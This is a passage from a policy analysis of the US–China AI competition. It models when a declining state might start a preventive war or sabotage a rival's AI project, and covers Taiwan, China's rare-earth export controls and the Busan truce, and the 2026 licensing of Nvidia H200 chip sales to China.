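(p1 − p2) × V2 > (1 − p1) × V1 + c

The left side is what the state loses later through its decline. The right side is what it loses by fighting, namely the largest extra concession available today and the cost of the war.

In an invented example, the stakes are worth 10 now and 90 later, the two states are equally strong today, and a war costs the declining state 20.

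| | Small expected shift | Large expected shift |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning now | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Chance of winning later | 40 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Value of fighting now | 50 − 20 = 30 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Most it can get from peace | 10 + 36 = 46 | 10 + 9 = 19 |
| Better choice | Peace | War |

War becomes the better choice for the declining state only if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about 28 percentage points, to below about 22 per cent. If the shift is large, both states would prefer a deal to war in which the rising state gave up a further 12 points later. The declining state would get 31 instead of 30, and the rising state would keep 69, far more than it could expect from a war. The deal fails because the rising state would later have no reason to honour it.

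The example also shows why sabotage is attractive. Suppose that the declining state loses 5 by attacking the rival's AI project, and that the attack limits the fall to 40 per cent. It can then get up to 41, more than from either war or doing nothing. This is the logic of MAIM, and it explains why Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a state unable to sabotage might turn to war.

Uncertainty makes war less attractive in this example. If the large shift is only possible, and the two sides otherwise stay equal, the declining state does better by fighting only if it is at least about 69 per cent sure that the shift is coming. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash apply a wider set of such variables to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos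 en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty could make the pressure to act especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they cannot measure.

Nuclear weapons may limit how far the weaker side can fall. Fearon makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He doubts that AI could find and destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, because nobody could test such an attack, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off the internet. A country with far better AI still could not safely invade one with nuclear weapons. If those weapons guaranteed China the equivalent of a 30 per cent share in the example, peace would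 be worth up to 37 to China, and China would have no reason to fight.

In the same collection, however, Mueller warns that the fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if the strike were technically impossible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which of them is ahead.

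Chip controls alone seem to shift power in a series of small steps rather than one large one. A fixed threshold widens the gap each year, and both sides can see it happening. When power shifts slowly, the stronger side can keep the peace by making a large enough concession at each stage. The controls are more dangerous when combined with a recursion, because they could determine which country has enough compute to start one and how far behind the other is when it does.

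Neither government has shown much sign so far of making this calculation. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A government that does not expect to lose everything has no reason to attack, so the lack of preventive attacks is weak evidence that MAIM works.

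### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely place for a war between the United States and China, and TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips there. When Chinese companies could buy those chips, a war that destroyed the factories would have hurt both countries. The controls have already cut China off from most of those chips, so losing the factories would now hurt China much less but would still hurt the United States. A war might even narrow the compute gap, because American companies would lose their main source of new chips.

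This argument combines two effects, a lower cost of war for China and a possible gain from fighting one. The first effect is probably small. Brookings (2026) estimates that a war over Taiwan would kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people on each side and could cost the world economy tens of trillions of dollars. All the chips that China bought in 2024 cost a small fraction of that. Suppose that a war would have cost China $2 trillion before the controls, including $200 billion for the loss of four years' supply of TSMC's best AI chips at $50 billion a year. Because China has already lost those chips, a war would now cost it one-tenth less. In the two-period example, lowering the cost from 20 to 18 reduces the shift needed to trigger a war from about 28 percentage points to about 26. That difference could matter only to a government already close to fighting.

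China also still depends on Taiwan for chips that the controls do not cover. TSMC makes the processors that Qualcomm and MediaTek design for many Chinese phones. A war would also threaten China's exports, its seaborne oil and its access to foreign finance, none of which the AI controls have affected.

The second effect could be larger if Beijing believed that AI would decide the balance of power. Market prices would then greatly understate the factories' value to the United States. But destroying them would only slow American progress. The United States would keep its much larger stock of installed chips, while China would have to catch up during a war, using factories that still needed foreign parts. Advanced chip plants in the United States would further reduce China's gain from destroying those in Taiwan. They might also make Washington less willing to defend the island, which would lower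 the risk to China.

A blockade fits the argument better than an invasion. China could stop chips from leaving Taiwan without destroying the factories, and with much smaller losses than a landing would bring. Under the controls, losing the most advanced chips would hurt the United States first. Beijing could also offer to lift the blockade in return for concessions, which would give it leverage it could not get from ruined factories.

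Under the model, China also has a reason to wait, because it may be the rising military power around Taiwan. Brookings cites projections of a continued Chinese military build-up, and signs that some American policymakers already doubt that the United States could defeat an invasion. A state whose chances of winning are improving has no reason to fight early. The chip controls could bring on a war only if China's leaders expected American AI to cancel out those gains soon enough to make waiting riskier than fighting.

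The record so far does not show that the controls have changed China's plans for Taiwan. In a survey by Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, experts largely agreed that China was unlikely to invade. At the end of December 2025, China held its largest drills around the island to date. *Trump's Taiwan Gamble* says they were widely seen as a rehearsal for a blockade and precision strikes. But China also held large drills there in August 2022, two months before the first broad chip controls, and its claim to Taiwan predates the AI industry by decades.

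### The case for a clear lead

Some analysts think a large and obvious American lead would be safer than near parity. They argue that a rival with no realistic chance of catching up has less reason to race. On this view, the controls make a crash programme look pointless by limiting China's compute. Wildeford and Delaney describe a matching military policy, under which the United States would harden its data centres, conceal its progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this policy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules, and it would keep a decisive American victory possible.

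The early nuclear age is a partial test of whether a large lead is stable. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. In those years the Soviet Union did not attack to prevent the gap from growing, which supports the view that a lead is stable, but it did accelerate its own programme. Chips may be harder to copy than the first bombs were, but the precedent offers little support for the idea that a country far behind stops trying to catch up.

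A lead might also give the United States time for safety work. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a comfortable lead would let the country slow down at the critical stage, whereas a lead of a month or two would leave no time for caution. If American laboratories were two years ahead, they could spend nine months testing a dangerous system and still be fifteen months ahead. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind, in which case a nine-month pause would have put China three months ahead.

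Chip controls can support this argument only if they delay Chinese models, not just limit Chinese compute, and only if American companies use the time for safety. Those companies also compete with one another, so even a two-year lead over DeepSeek would not ease the pressure on OpenAI from Google. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote in the 2025 collection that competition was already leading companies to neglect safety and security. Abiri thinks that leads in AI disappear too quickly to justify sacrificing safety rules, and he traces how officials and companies have used the race with China to argue against regulation. His evidence suggests that governments may use the extra time to move faster, though it does not refute the case for a lead.

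Besides the commitment problem, Fearon's 1995 article attributed some wars to private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, so both may expect to win. A clear lead reduces this danger because it leaves less room for disagreement about who is stronger. Sarah Kreps similarly argues in the 2025 collection that the most dangerous time is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, and that a faster, more transparent race could be steadier. A lead can therefore make war by miscalculation less likely but preventive war more likely. The added risk of preventive war is probably the larger effect when the weaker side expects the gap to grow quickly, and the reduced risk of miscalculation is probably larger when the gap is stable.

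The United States can also try to make its lead less frightening, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how it could persuade rivals that it would not use advanced AI to trample them. The paper argues that even without full trust, a modest increase in rivals' confidence might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. In the two-period example, China's estimate of the chance of a ruinous shift would have to fall below 69 per cent. Washington would find it harder to reassure China while its declared aim was to keep as large a lead as possible.

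## April to November 2025: China answers with rare earths

### Gallium, germanium and antimony

China first used minerals against the chip controls in the summer of 2023, when it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that go into semiconductors, satellites and military equipment. It extended the requirement to some graphite that December and to antimony in September 2024. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced a ban aimed only at the United States. The ban had two clauses, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The first barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. The second generally prohibited sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard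 materials to anyone in the United States and tightened checks on graphite.

China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium but mines only 36 per cent of its antimony, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Gallium therefore meets Fishman's test for a chokepoint, which requires a near monopoly, but antimony mining does not. The controls raised prices. In 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) found that gallium cost around five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times. But these markets are small, and the ban did not deter the Biden administration from issuing the AI Diffusion Rule six weeks later.

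### Licences for magnets and for the H20

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on most of America's trading partners. Two days later China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths to any country, along with magnets and other materials containing them. The seven were samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Within days, each government had raised its tariffs on the other's goods above 100 per cent.

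The strongest permanent magnets consist mainly of neodymium, iron and boron. Manufacturers often add a little dysprosium or terbium so that the magnets keep their strength when hot, as in an electric car's motor. China required licenses to export these two additives but not neodymium. This gave it control over the magnets that carmakers and weapons manufacturers find hardest to do without, though it was licensing only a small tonnage of metal. It also controlled exports of yttrium, which is used in coatings that protect jet engines from heat.

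On 9 April the American government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay just below the 2023 thresholds. Malay Mail reported that the government feared buyers would use H20s in supercomputers. AMD and Intel received similar letters, according to Triolo's *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, so BIS can impose a new requirement without writing a public rule.

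NVIDIA (2025) had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter arrived and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and for components it had promised to buy, because it had designed the chip mainly for China. It expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 revenue the following quarter. The company could bear this, since its total revenue had grown by 69 per cent in a year to $44.1 billion.

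China introduced its rare earth licences five days before the H20 letter, so they cannot have been a response to it. The immediate provocation was the tariffs. Triolo, a consultant who is critical of the chip controls, argues that the accumulated American controls had pushed Beijing to build a serious control system of its own from 2022. On his account, the tariffs only gave China an occasion to use it.

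### Factory stoppages and the design software dispute

Chinese magnet exports fell sharply in April and May. The IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025) reports that carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere struggled to find magnets, and that some cut production or temporarily closed factories. China still allowed sales, but exporters had to wait for licences, and manufacturers with small stocks could not wait that long.

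The damage came mainly from shortages rather than higher prices. Rare earths make up less than 1 per cent of a car's value, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would raise the cost of a car by 0.1 per cent. Carmakers could easily have paid that, but they could not sell cars with missing motors.

In Geneva on 12 May the two governments agreed to cut most of their new tariffs for 90 days, and China promised to suspend its other countermeasures. American officials soon complained that rare earth licences were arriving too slowly. In late May BIS sent letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA restricting their sales of chip design software to China. Washington also restricted sales of some aircraft parts, according to Mondaq. After talks in London on 9 and 10 June, China agreed to speed up the licences and the United States agreed to lift its new restrictions. The software companies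 resumed sales in early July, after about five weeks.

Magnet exports recovered over the summer and reached 6,146 tonnes in August, a seven-month high, according to Telegraph India's *China's rare earth magnet exports dip 6.1% in September* (2025). In July, Washington told Nvidia that it would grant export licences for the H20, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said this was part of the agreement on magnets. Beijing then reportedly told Chinese companies not to buy the H20 and to choose domestic chips instead.

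Washington arguably gave up one of its strongest sources of leverage to get magnets shipped, since CSIS had judged design software especially hard for Huawei to replace. But the software controls may also have worked, because China did speed up the licences. The London deal shows that both governments now treated technology controls as things to trade. As recently as 2023, BIS had said that the risk of Chinese retaliation would not deter it.

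### The rule on affiliates

On 29 September BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions automatically to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Previously, the restrictions had covered only the organisations named on the list, so a listed company could buy American goods through an unlisted subsidiary. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) explains that BIS added up the stakes of different owners, including indirect stakes. If one listed company held 30 per cent of a manufacturer and another held 25 per cent, the manufacturer was covered, although neither owned half of it.

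BIS expected only about 245 more licence applications a year, but exporters would also have to trace the owners of every Chinese customer, which was the larger burden. Crosignani and colleagues had found that American suppliers withdrew from unlisted Chinese customers after a listing, and this rule gave them more reason to do so.

The dispute also reached beyond China. Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple car chips worth a few cents each, belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List. At the end of September the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, citing management failures. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and carmakers that had just secured magnets ran short of chips.

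### The measures of 9 October

Ten days after the affiliates rule, MOFCOM announced a set of new controls on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials. Its spokesman presented them as a response to the American rule and to buyers who were diverting Chinese materials to other uses, according to Mondaq. The most far-reaching was Notice 61, which applied Chinese law to trade between other countries. Under MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export a listed item if any of these conditions held:

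- The item was made abroad, and the specified Chinese rare earths in it accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of its value.
- A manufacturer had made it abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths or for making magnets.
- The item itself came from China.

The listed items included heat-resistant magnets, components containing them, and sputtering targets. (A sputtering target is a block of metal from which chipmakers knock off atoms to coat a wafer with a thin film.)

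A German company that sells an American carmaker a $200 motor with 30 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium in its magnets would need Beijing's permission, because the dysprosium makes up 0.15 per cent of the motor's value and the threshold for the specified metals is 0.1 per cent. The IEA's price calculation implies that all the rare earths in a car come to about 0.05 per cent of its cost, so a finished car would normally stay below the threshold even if China counted it as a listed item. The notice therefore mainly affected parts suppliers.

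Notice 61 followed American law closely. Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths* matches the 0.1 per cent clause to the American rule on foreign goods with American content, and the technology clause to the foreign direct product rule. The American threshold for sales to China is usually 25 per cent, although BIS had set it at zero for two of ASML's lithography machines. China's 2020 export control law had already created the legal power to apply export controls abroad. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) calls Notice 61 the ministry's first detailed interpretation of that power.

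The ministry would in principle refuse licences for foreign military users, and for organisations on China's own control lists together with subsidiaries in which they held at least half the shares. That copied the affiliates rule. It would decide case by case if the buyer wanted the goods for any of the following:

- developing or producing logic chips of the 14-nanometre class or finer, or memory chips with 256 or more layers;
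- making the equipment or materials for those chips;
- AI research with potential military uses.

TSMC, Samsung, Micron and ASML would have fallen under this review. BIS had set its own 2022 threshold for logic chips at almost the same level. Case-by-case review was milder than a presumption of denial, but it would have let Beijing slow deliveries to the most advanced chip factories whenever it wanted a concession.

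Other notices made it harder for foreigners to build a rival industry. MOFCOM added five more rare earths, among them holmium, which magnet makers had been adopting to replace the metals controlled in April. It required licences for processing equipment, and Notice 62 restricted the know-how. The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements* illustrates the importance of know-how with the example of MP Materials, the leading American producer, which relied on help from a Chinese company, Shenghe Resources, when it developed the Mountain Pass mine in 2017.

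MOFCOM said the new controls were limited in scope, according to SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025). President Trump threatened to impose an additional 100 per cent tariff from 1 November, introduce new controls on "critical software", and cancel his planned meeting with Xi Jinping. It is unknown how strictly China would have enforced its rules abroad, because the two leaders met before the clauses on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December.

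### The truce in Busan

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) and the two governments' later notices set out the main suspensions.

| Measure | Suspended by | Original end of suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule | United States | 9 November 2026 |
| Higher "reciprocal" tariffs | United States | 10 November 2026 |
| Measures against Chinese shipping | United States | November 2026 |
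| Controls of 9 October on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials | China | 10 November 2026 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | China | 27 November 2026 |

The United States also took 10 percentage points off the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl. China agreed to buy American soybeans, let Nexperia's Chinese plants export again, and end its investigations of American chip companies. Both governments wrote the deal so that they could easily resume the pressure. BIS's suspension included text that would restore the affiliates rule on 10 November 2026, and China could bring back its mineral ban by letting the pause expire. Beijing later extended both of its pauses into January 2027.

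The White House announced that China would issue general licences for American users of rare earths and other minerals. A general licence lets an approved buyer receive repeated shipments, but the government can withdraw it. China also kept its April licensing system and its ban on sales to American military users. The White House therefore overstated what China gave up when it described the licences as the "de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". A year later, in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund likewise described China's pause as falling short of eliminating its control regime.

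The United States likewise kept its 2022, 2023 and 2024 rules on chips, memory and chipmaking machines. It suspended only one export control, the affiliates rule, which was six weeks old.

According to the Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), the truce also rested on a tacit understanding, which the White House did not list, that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions as long as Chinese minerals kept flowing. Some of what followed fits that description. Triolo reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon withdrew an updated list of Chinese "military companies" under pressure from the White House.

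Because the bargain was unwritten, the two sides could disagree about what counted as a breach. On 8 June the United States expanded its list of military companies. Two weeks later China responded with a list of its own, restricting exports to ten American organisations but leaving the general flow of minerals alone. The ten included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, the two companies Washington was relying on to replace Chinese magnets. SMM's *China Hits Back* describes the restrictions as largely symbolic for China's magnet exports, but predicts that they will raise costs and cause delays for American rare earth projects.

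### How far shipments recovered

Magnet shipments to the United States rose from 420.5 tonnes in September 2025 to 656.3 tonnes in October, the month of the summit, according to UNN's *China's rare earth magnet exports to US hit nine-month high*. But they averaged 479 tonnes a month in the first half of 2026, compared with 586 tonnes from 2022 to 2024, according to The Business Times' *China exports 20% fewer magnets to US despite trade truce* (2026). Shipments were 512 tonnes in August, and The Business Times' *China rare earth magnet exports to US drop before Xi-Trump meet* (2026) puts the monthly average for the year to that point at 504 tonnes.

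About four-fifths of the earlier trade had returned. Licensing may not explain the whole shortfall. Tariffs also gave American companies a reason to buy less from China, and the customs figures exclude magnets inside finished products, so a company that switched to importing complete motors would appear to have stopped buying magnets.

Yttrium exports recovered much less. In February 2026 the price of yttrium was nearly 70 times higher than a year earlier, and shortages had forced some aerospace and chip companies to stop production, according to Dân Việt's *Trung Quốc xuất khẩu sang Mỹ số lượng lớn loại đất hiếm* (2026). In March a single shipment of 60 tonnes raised the total the United States had received since the April 2025 controls by half, but twelve-month exports were still down by 75 per cent. At a meeting in Beijing in May, China promised Trump that it would address American concerns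 about yttrium and three other minerals. Shipments rose again in July, according to Smith's *China exports to US rise of rare earth critical to aerospace sector* (2026).

American officials disagreed about whether China was keeping its word. Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, gave it a "passing grade" in May and later called its compliance "not perfect". White House staff told Bloomberg that China was not honouring the deal as they understood it, but Trump and other senior officials were reluctant to press the matter. MOFCOM maintained that it approved applications for legitimate civilian use, according to Global Times' *China's Jan-July rare-earth exports fall 10%* (2026). Gulf News' *Why rare earths are becoming the 'new oil'* reports that some Chinese companies declined to ship to American customers for fear of repercussions from Beijing. If so, shipments could fall short even when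 MOFCOM refused no applications.

### Chips and magnets as levers

Rare-earth controls do harm faster than chip controls because factories use up magnets, while data centres can keep using the chips they have. A Chinese data centre that normally replaces a fifth of its chips each year would still have four-fifths of them a year after a complete cut-off. A car factory with six weeks' supply of magnets would stop in the seventh week. ZTE, which needed American parts for every product it made, also stopped within weeks in 2018, so the speed depends on how the buyer uses the goods and not on which country withholds them. The chip controls widen the capability gap, because Chinese developers can keep working but fall further behind in compute as American companies add newer chips.

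China's controls also affect more industries than the American ones. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* estimates that the suspended October controls, if fully applied, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion in the United States. Cars account for over $3 trillion of the total. The estimate is best read as an upper limit, because it counts the full value of goods that need a rare earth part, and in a real cut-off some companies would draw on stocks, redesign products or pay others to give up their supplies. The American controls directly affect AI developers, cloud companies and chipmakers, and will affect other Chinese industries if those come to depend on running large AI models.

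Smuggling also weakens China's controls less than America's. In the first ten months of 2026 China exported 48,097 tonnes of rare earth ores, metals and compounds for $584 million, according to The Tribune's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026). At that average price of about $12 a kilogram, a 20-tonne container is worth about $240,000, less than a typical server with eight H100s. Heavy rare earths such as terbium cost far more per kilogram and would better justify the risk. But in 2026 dysprosium and terbium still cost around five times as much in Europe as in China, so smugglers had not moved enough to close the gap. Most of the material also starts out inside China's borders, while Washington has to police chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and that dealers can resell from anywhere in Asia. A Chinese company can also rent a chip it cannot import, whereas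 a carmaker needs the magnet itself.

The cost to the sender differs even more. China's rare earth exports fell by 8.7 per cent in volume over those ten months but rose by 46 per cent in value. The controls probably contributed to the higher prices, though growing demand did too. Nvidia's expected loss of $8 billion in one quarter exceeds the value of eleven years of these exports at their 2026 rate. The figures exclude magnets, which would narrow the difference. So far, S in the earlier formula, the yearly cost to the sender, is close to zero for China.

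For both chip and rare-earth controls, much depends on N, the number of years the target needs to find a substitute. Huawei needed about three years to replace its phone chips. For rare earths, finding a substitute gets harder at each later stage of production.

| Stage | China's share of world output in 2024 | Share of 2035 demand outside China that existing non-Chinese plants could meet, with planned expansions |
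|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60 per cent | About 50 per cent |
| Refining | 91 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Magnets | 94 per cent | Well below 20 per cent |

New rare earth mines take about eight years to develop on average, and the know-how and equipment for the later stages of production are mostly Chinese. Only one company outside China supplies the equipment for grain boundary diffusion, a technique for improving magnets, and it reportedly charges more than ten times as much as Chinese suppliers. The IEA estimates that building supply chains outside China would require around $60 billion of investment over ten years, a small sum by the standards of the AI industry. Replacing ASML and TSMC would cost far more and involve harder engineering.

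### Whether China gained the upper hand

Triolo expects China's mineral licensing to constrain American action against China for at least a decade. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a briefing on American dependence on Chinese rare earths, points out that by May 2026 Washington was listing access to minerals as a negotiating gain, though it had previously had that access freely. The American concessions of 2025 also support Triolo's forecast. Washington withdrew the software restrictions, promised licences for the H20 and suspended the affiliates rule, and in each case the supply of minerals was part of the negotiation.

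But the Busan deal removed none of the Biden-era export controls. According to Malay Mail, Trump said in December 2025 that he had agreed with Xi to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a better chip than the H20. However, Cyprus Mail (2026) reports that the United States refused to negotiate over its chip controls at the September 2026 summit. China also withdrew its most ambitious measure within a month, after it had alarmed Europe and Japan as well as the United States and led to the threat of a 100 per cent tariff. China's rare earth controls worked better at deterring new controls than at removing old ones. This is evidence that both countries are vulnerable to supply cuts, but the truce itself did little to change the American lead in compute.

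Those who expect China's leverage to weaken can point to early progress. China's share of rare earth refining fell from about 90 per cent in 2023 to roughly 85 per cent in 2025, according to a Reuters analysis reported by Gulf News. The Pentagon bought $400 million of shares in MP Materials, and American public funding for rare earth and magnet projects, excluding such stakes, reached about $7.6 billion in the 18 months to June 2026, according to Lebanon24's *واشنطن تبحث عن الاستقلال المعدني.. والصين تسيطر على السوق*. Buyers can also learn to use less, as Japan did when it cut its total use of rare earths by 30 per cent after China restricted exports in 2010.

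The same evidence suggests the change will be slow. If companies complete every project they have announced, China could still refine 70 to 73 per cent of the world's rare earths in 2035. Japan had more than a decade to prepare but was still exposed when China tightened controls on dual-use exports to it in January 2026. New suppliers also have to survive in the meantime, and operating costs for refining minerals are about 50 per cent higher on average outside the dominant producer. As Chris Kennedy of Bloomberg Economics observed before the September summit, each calm period that brings back cheap Chinese material gives Americans less urgent reason to pay for alternatives. China can therefore lengthen N by selling rare earths as well as by withholding them.

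Triolo's estimate of a decade is plausible for replacing all Chinese magnets, but the United States could reduce the threat sooner by first securing enough for weapons and the most exposed factories. That would matter most to the Pentagon's suppliers, because China has never exempted them from its ban and they gained nothing from the truce.

A stockpile would help sooner than new factories. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could hold a year's worth of the magnet materials they import from China for a net operating cost of around $200 million. Carmakers would then have a year, instead of a few weeks, to adjust to a cut-off. But most of the material would have to come from China, and MOFCOM can see from licence applications which buyers are ordering more than they use.

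## December 2025 to summer 2026: selling the H200 to China

### The 25 per cent payment

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the US government. This was a far larger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so its TPP is also 15,832, or 6.7 times the H20's. Its memory is about 40 per cent faster than the H100's. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits to China.

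The payment was legally awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees "in connection with" a licence application. The administration therefore collected the money as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia must bring them into the United States for testing and pay the tariff before sending them to China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the proclamation that imposed the tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumers and public bodies. The tariff may therefore apply to few chips other than those being re-exported.

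The Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether the tariff is lawful. It is based on a 1962 law that lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security, and a charge on chips that are imported only to be re-exported does little to adjust imports. Supporters could answer that Nvidia can avoid the tariff by making the chips in the United States, and that courts have usually given presidents some latitude under this law.

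The tariff imposes a cost on China only if Nvidia passes it on to Chinese buyers, who would then pay more for the same chip. If Nvidia absorbs it to keep the sale, the cost falls on an American company.

### What the January 2026 rule required

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It kept the 2023 licence thresholds but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

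The H200, with a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, is well within both limits. AMD's MI325X, the other chip the rule names, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so BIS seems to have set the limits to allow it. The limit on memory bandwidth was new. Only chips already on sale in the United States qualified, so Nvidia could not design a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it had with the H20.

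To get case-by-case review, the exporter also had to certify several things:

- **Supply:** Exports would not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips of similar or better quality for American users.
- **Volume:** The total computing power of the model exported to China and Macau would be at most half of what American customers had received since the model went on sale.
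- **Use:** The chips were not for military or intelligence users, who could not rent time on them either.
- **Customer checks:** The buyer had a procedure for screening its own customers. The exporter had to describe the buyer's physical security and list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- **Testing:** An independent American laboratory would check a sample from every shipment, on American soil, to confirm its specifications.

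The volume limit counts all American purchases since the chip's launch, so it allowed large exports even though American companies had almost stopped buying new H200s. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that argued against the sales, estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the limit permitted exports of 787,000 to one million H200s.

The new policy covered only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wanted H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial, as did anyone shipping them directly from Taiwan. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release that selling the H200 under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

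### Beijing limits its own buyers

Beijing had started turning away American chips before Trump's announcement. In 2025 its regulators banned imports of the H20 and of the RTX 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). In December officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they expected to need. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that the officials were considering limiting each company's imports based on how many Chinese accelerators it bought. By the time BIS posted its rule in January, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had said China was "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026).

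By January, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, and Nvidia restarted production to meet the demand. In early March, after making about 250,000, it stopped again because Beijing had not approved the imports. Later that month its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said production would resume because the approvals had come through.

In July Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, according to a report by The Information described in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The total might be below 200,000, and officials wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors for running models.

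A buyer has good reason to refuse a better chip if the seller's government may cut off the supply, as Washington had done with the H20. A company that builds its data centres and software around Nvidia's chips will suffer more from the next cut-off than one that has already put up with worse chips.

That risk only partly explains why the government had to intervene. Each Chinese company gains immediately from a better chip, while the harm to Chinese chipmakers from losing a customer is spread across the whole industry, so ByteDance has little reason to consider that harm and Beijing has more. Trump also gave Beijing another reason to limit the sales by saying publicly that they would reduce demand for Chinese chips.

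Beijing's split between training and running models was a compromise. The H200's speed and Nvidia's mature software help most in training. Running models, which IFP expects to account for up to two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, gives Chinese chipmakers a large and growing market.

This policy was expensive for Chinese companies. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. Nvidia reportedly charged Chinese buyers $27,000 per chip, or $216,000 for eight, though a server also contains other parts. American controls first made the chips scarce, but by then Washington had licensed far more H200s than Beijing would let in. Much of the high price was therefore a cost that Beijing chose to impose on its own companies.

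Although Beijing had limited their purchases of the H200, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent still preferred Nvidia. They ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with the American rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

### Approvals and deliveries

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing data that BIS normally keeps confidential. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips from Nvidia and AMD from December 2025 to May 2026, and BIS approved more than 879,000 in that period.

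According to Mathur in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, the approvals included 75,000 Nvidia H200s each for Alibaba and Tencent, and about as many for ByteDance. AMD could ship similar quantities of its chips to subsidiaries of Tencent and ByteDance. The documents listed all these orders as "not shipped".

About 31 per cent of the chips BIS approved were for four companies that the Pentagon says have links to the Chinese military: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* and doubted that officials had seriously reviewed the security risks. The approvals may still have complied with the January rule, which uses the export regulations' definition of a military user rather than the Pentagon's list.

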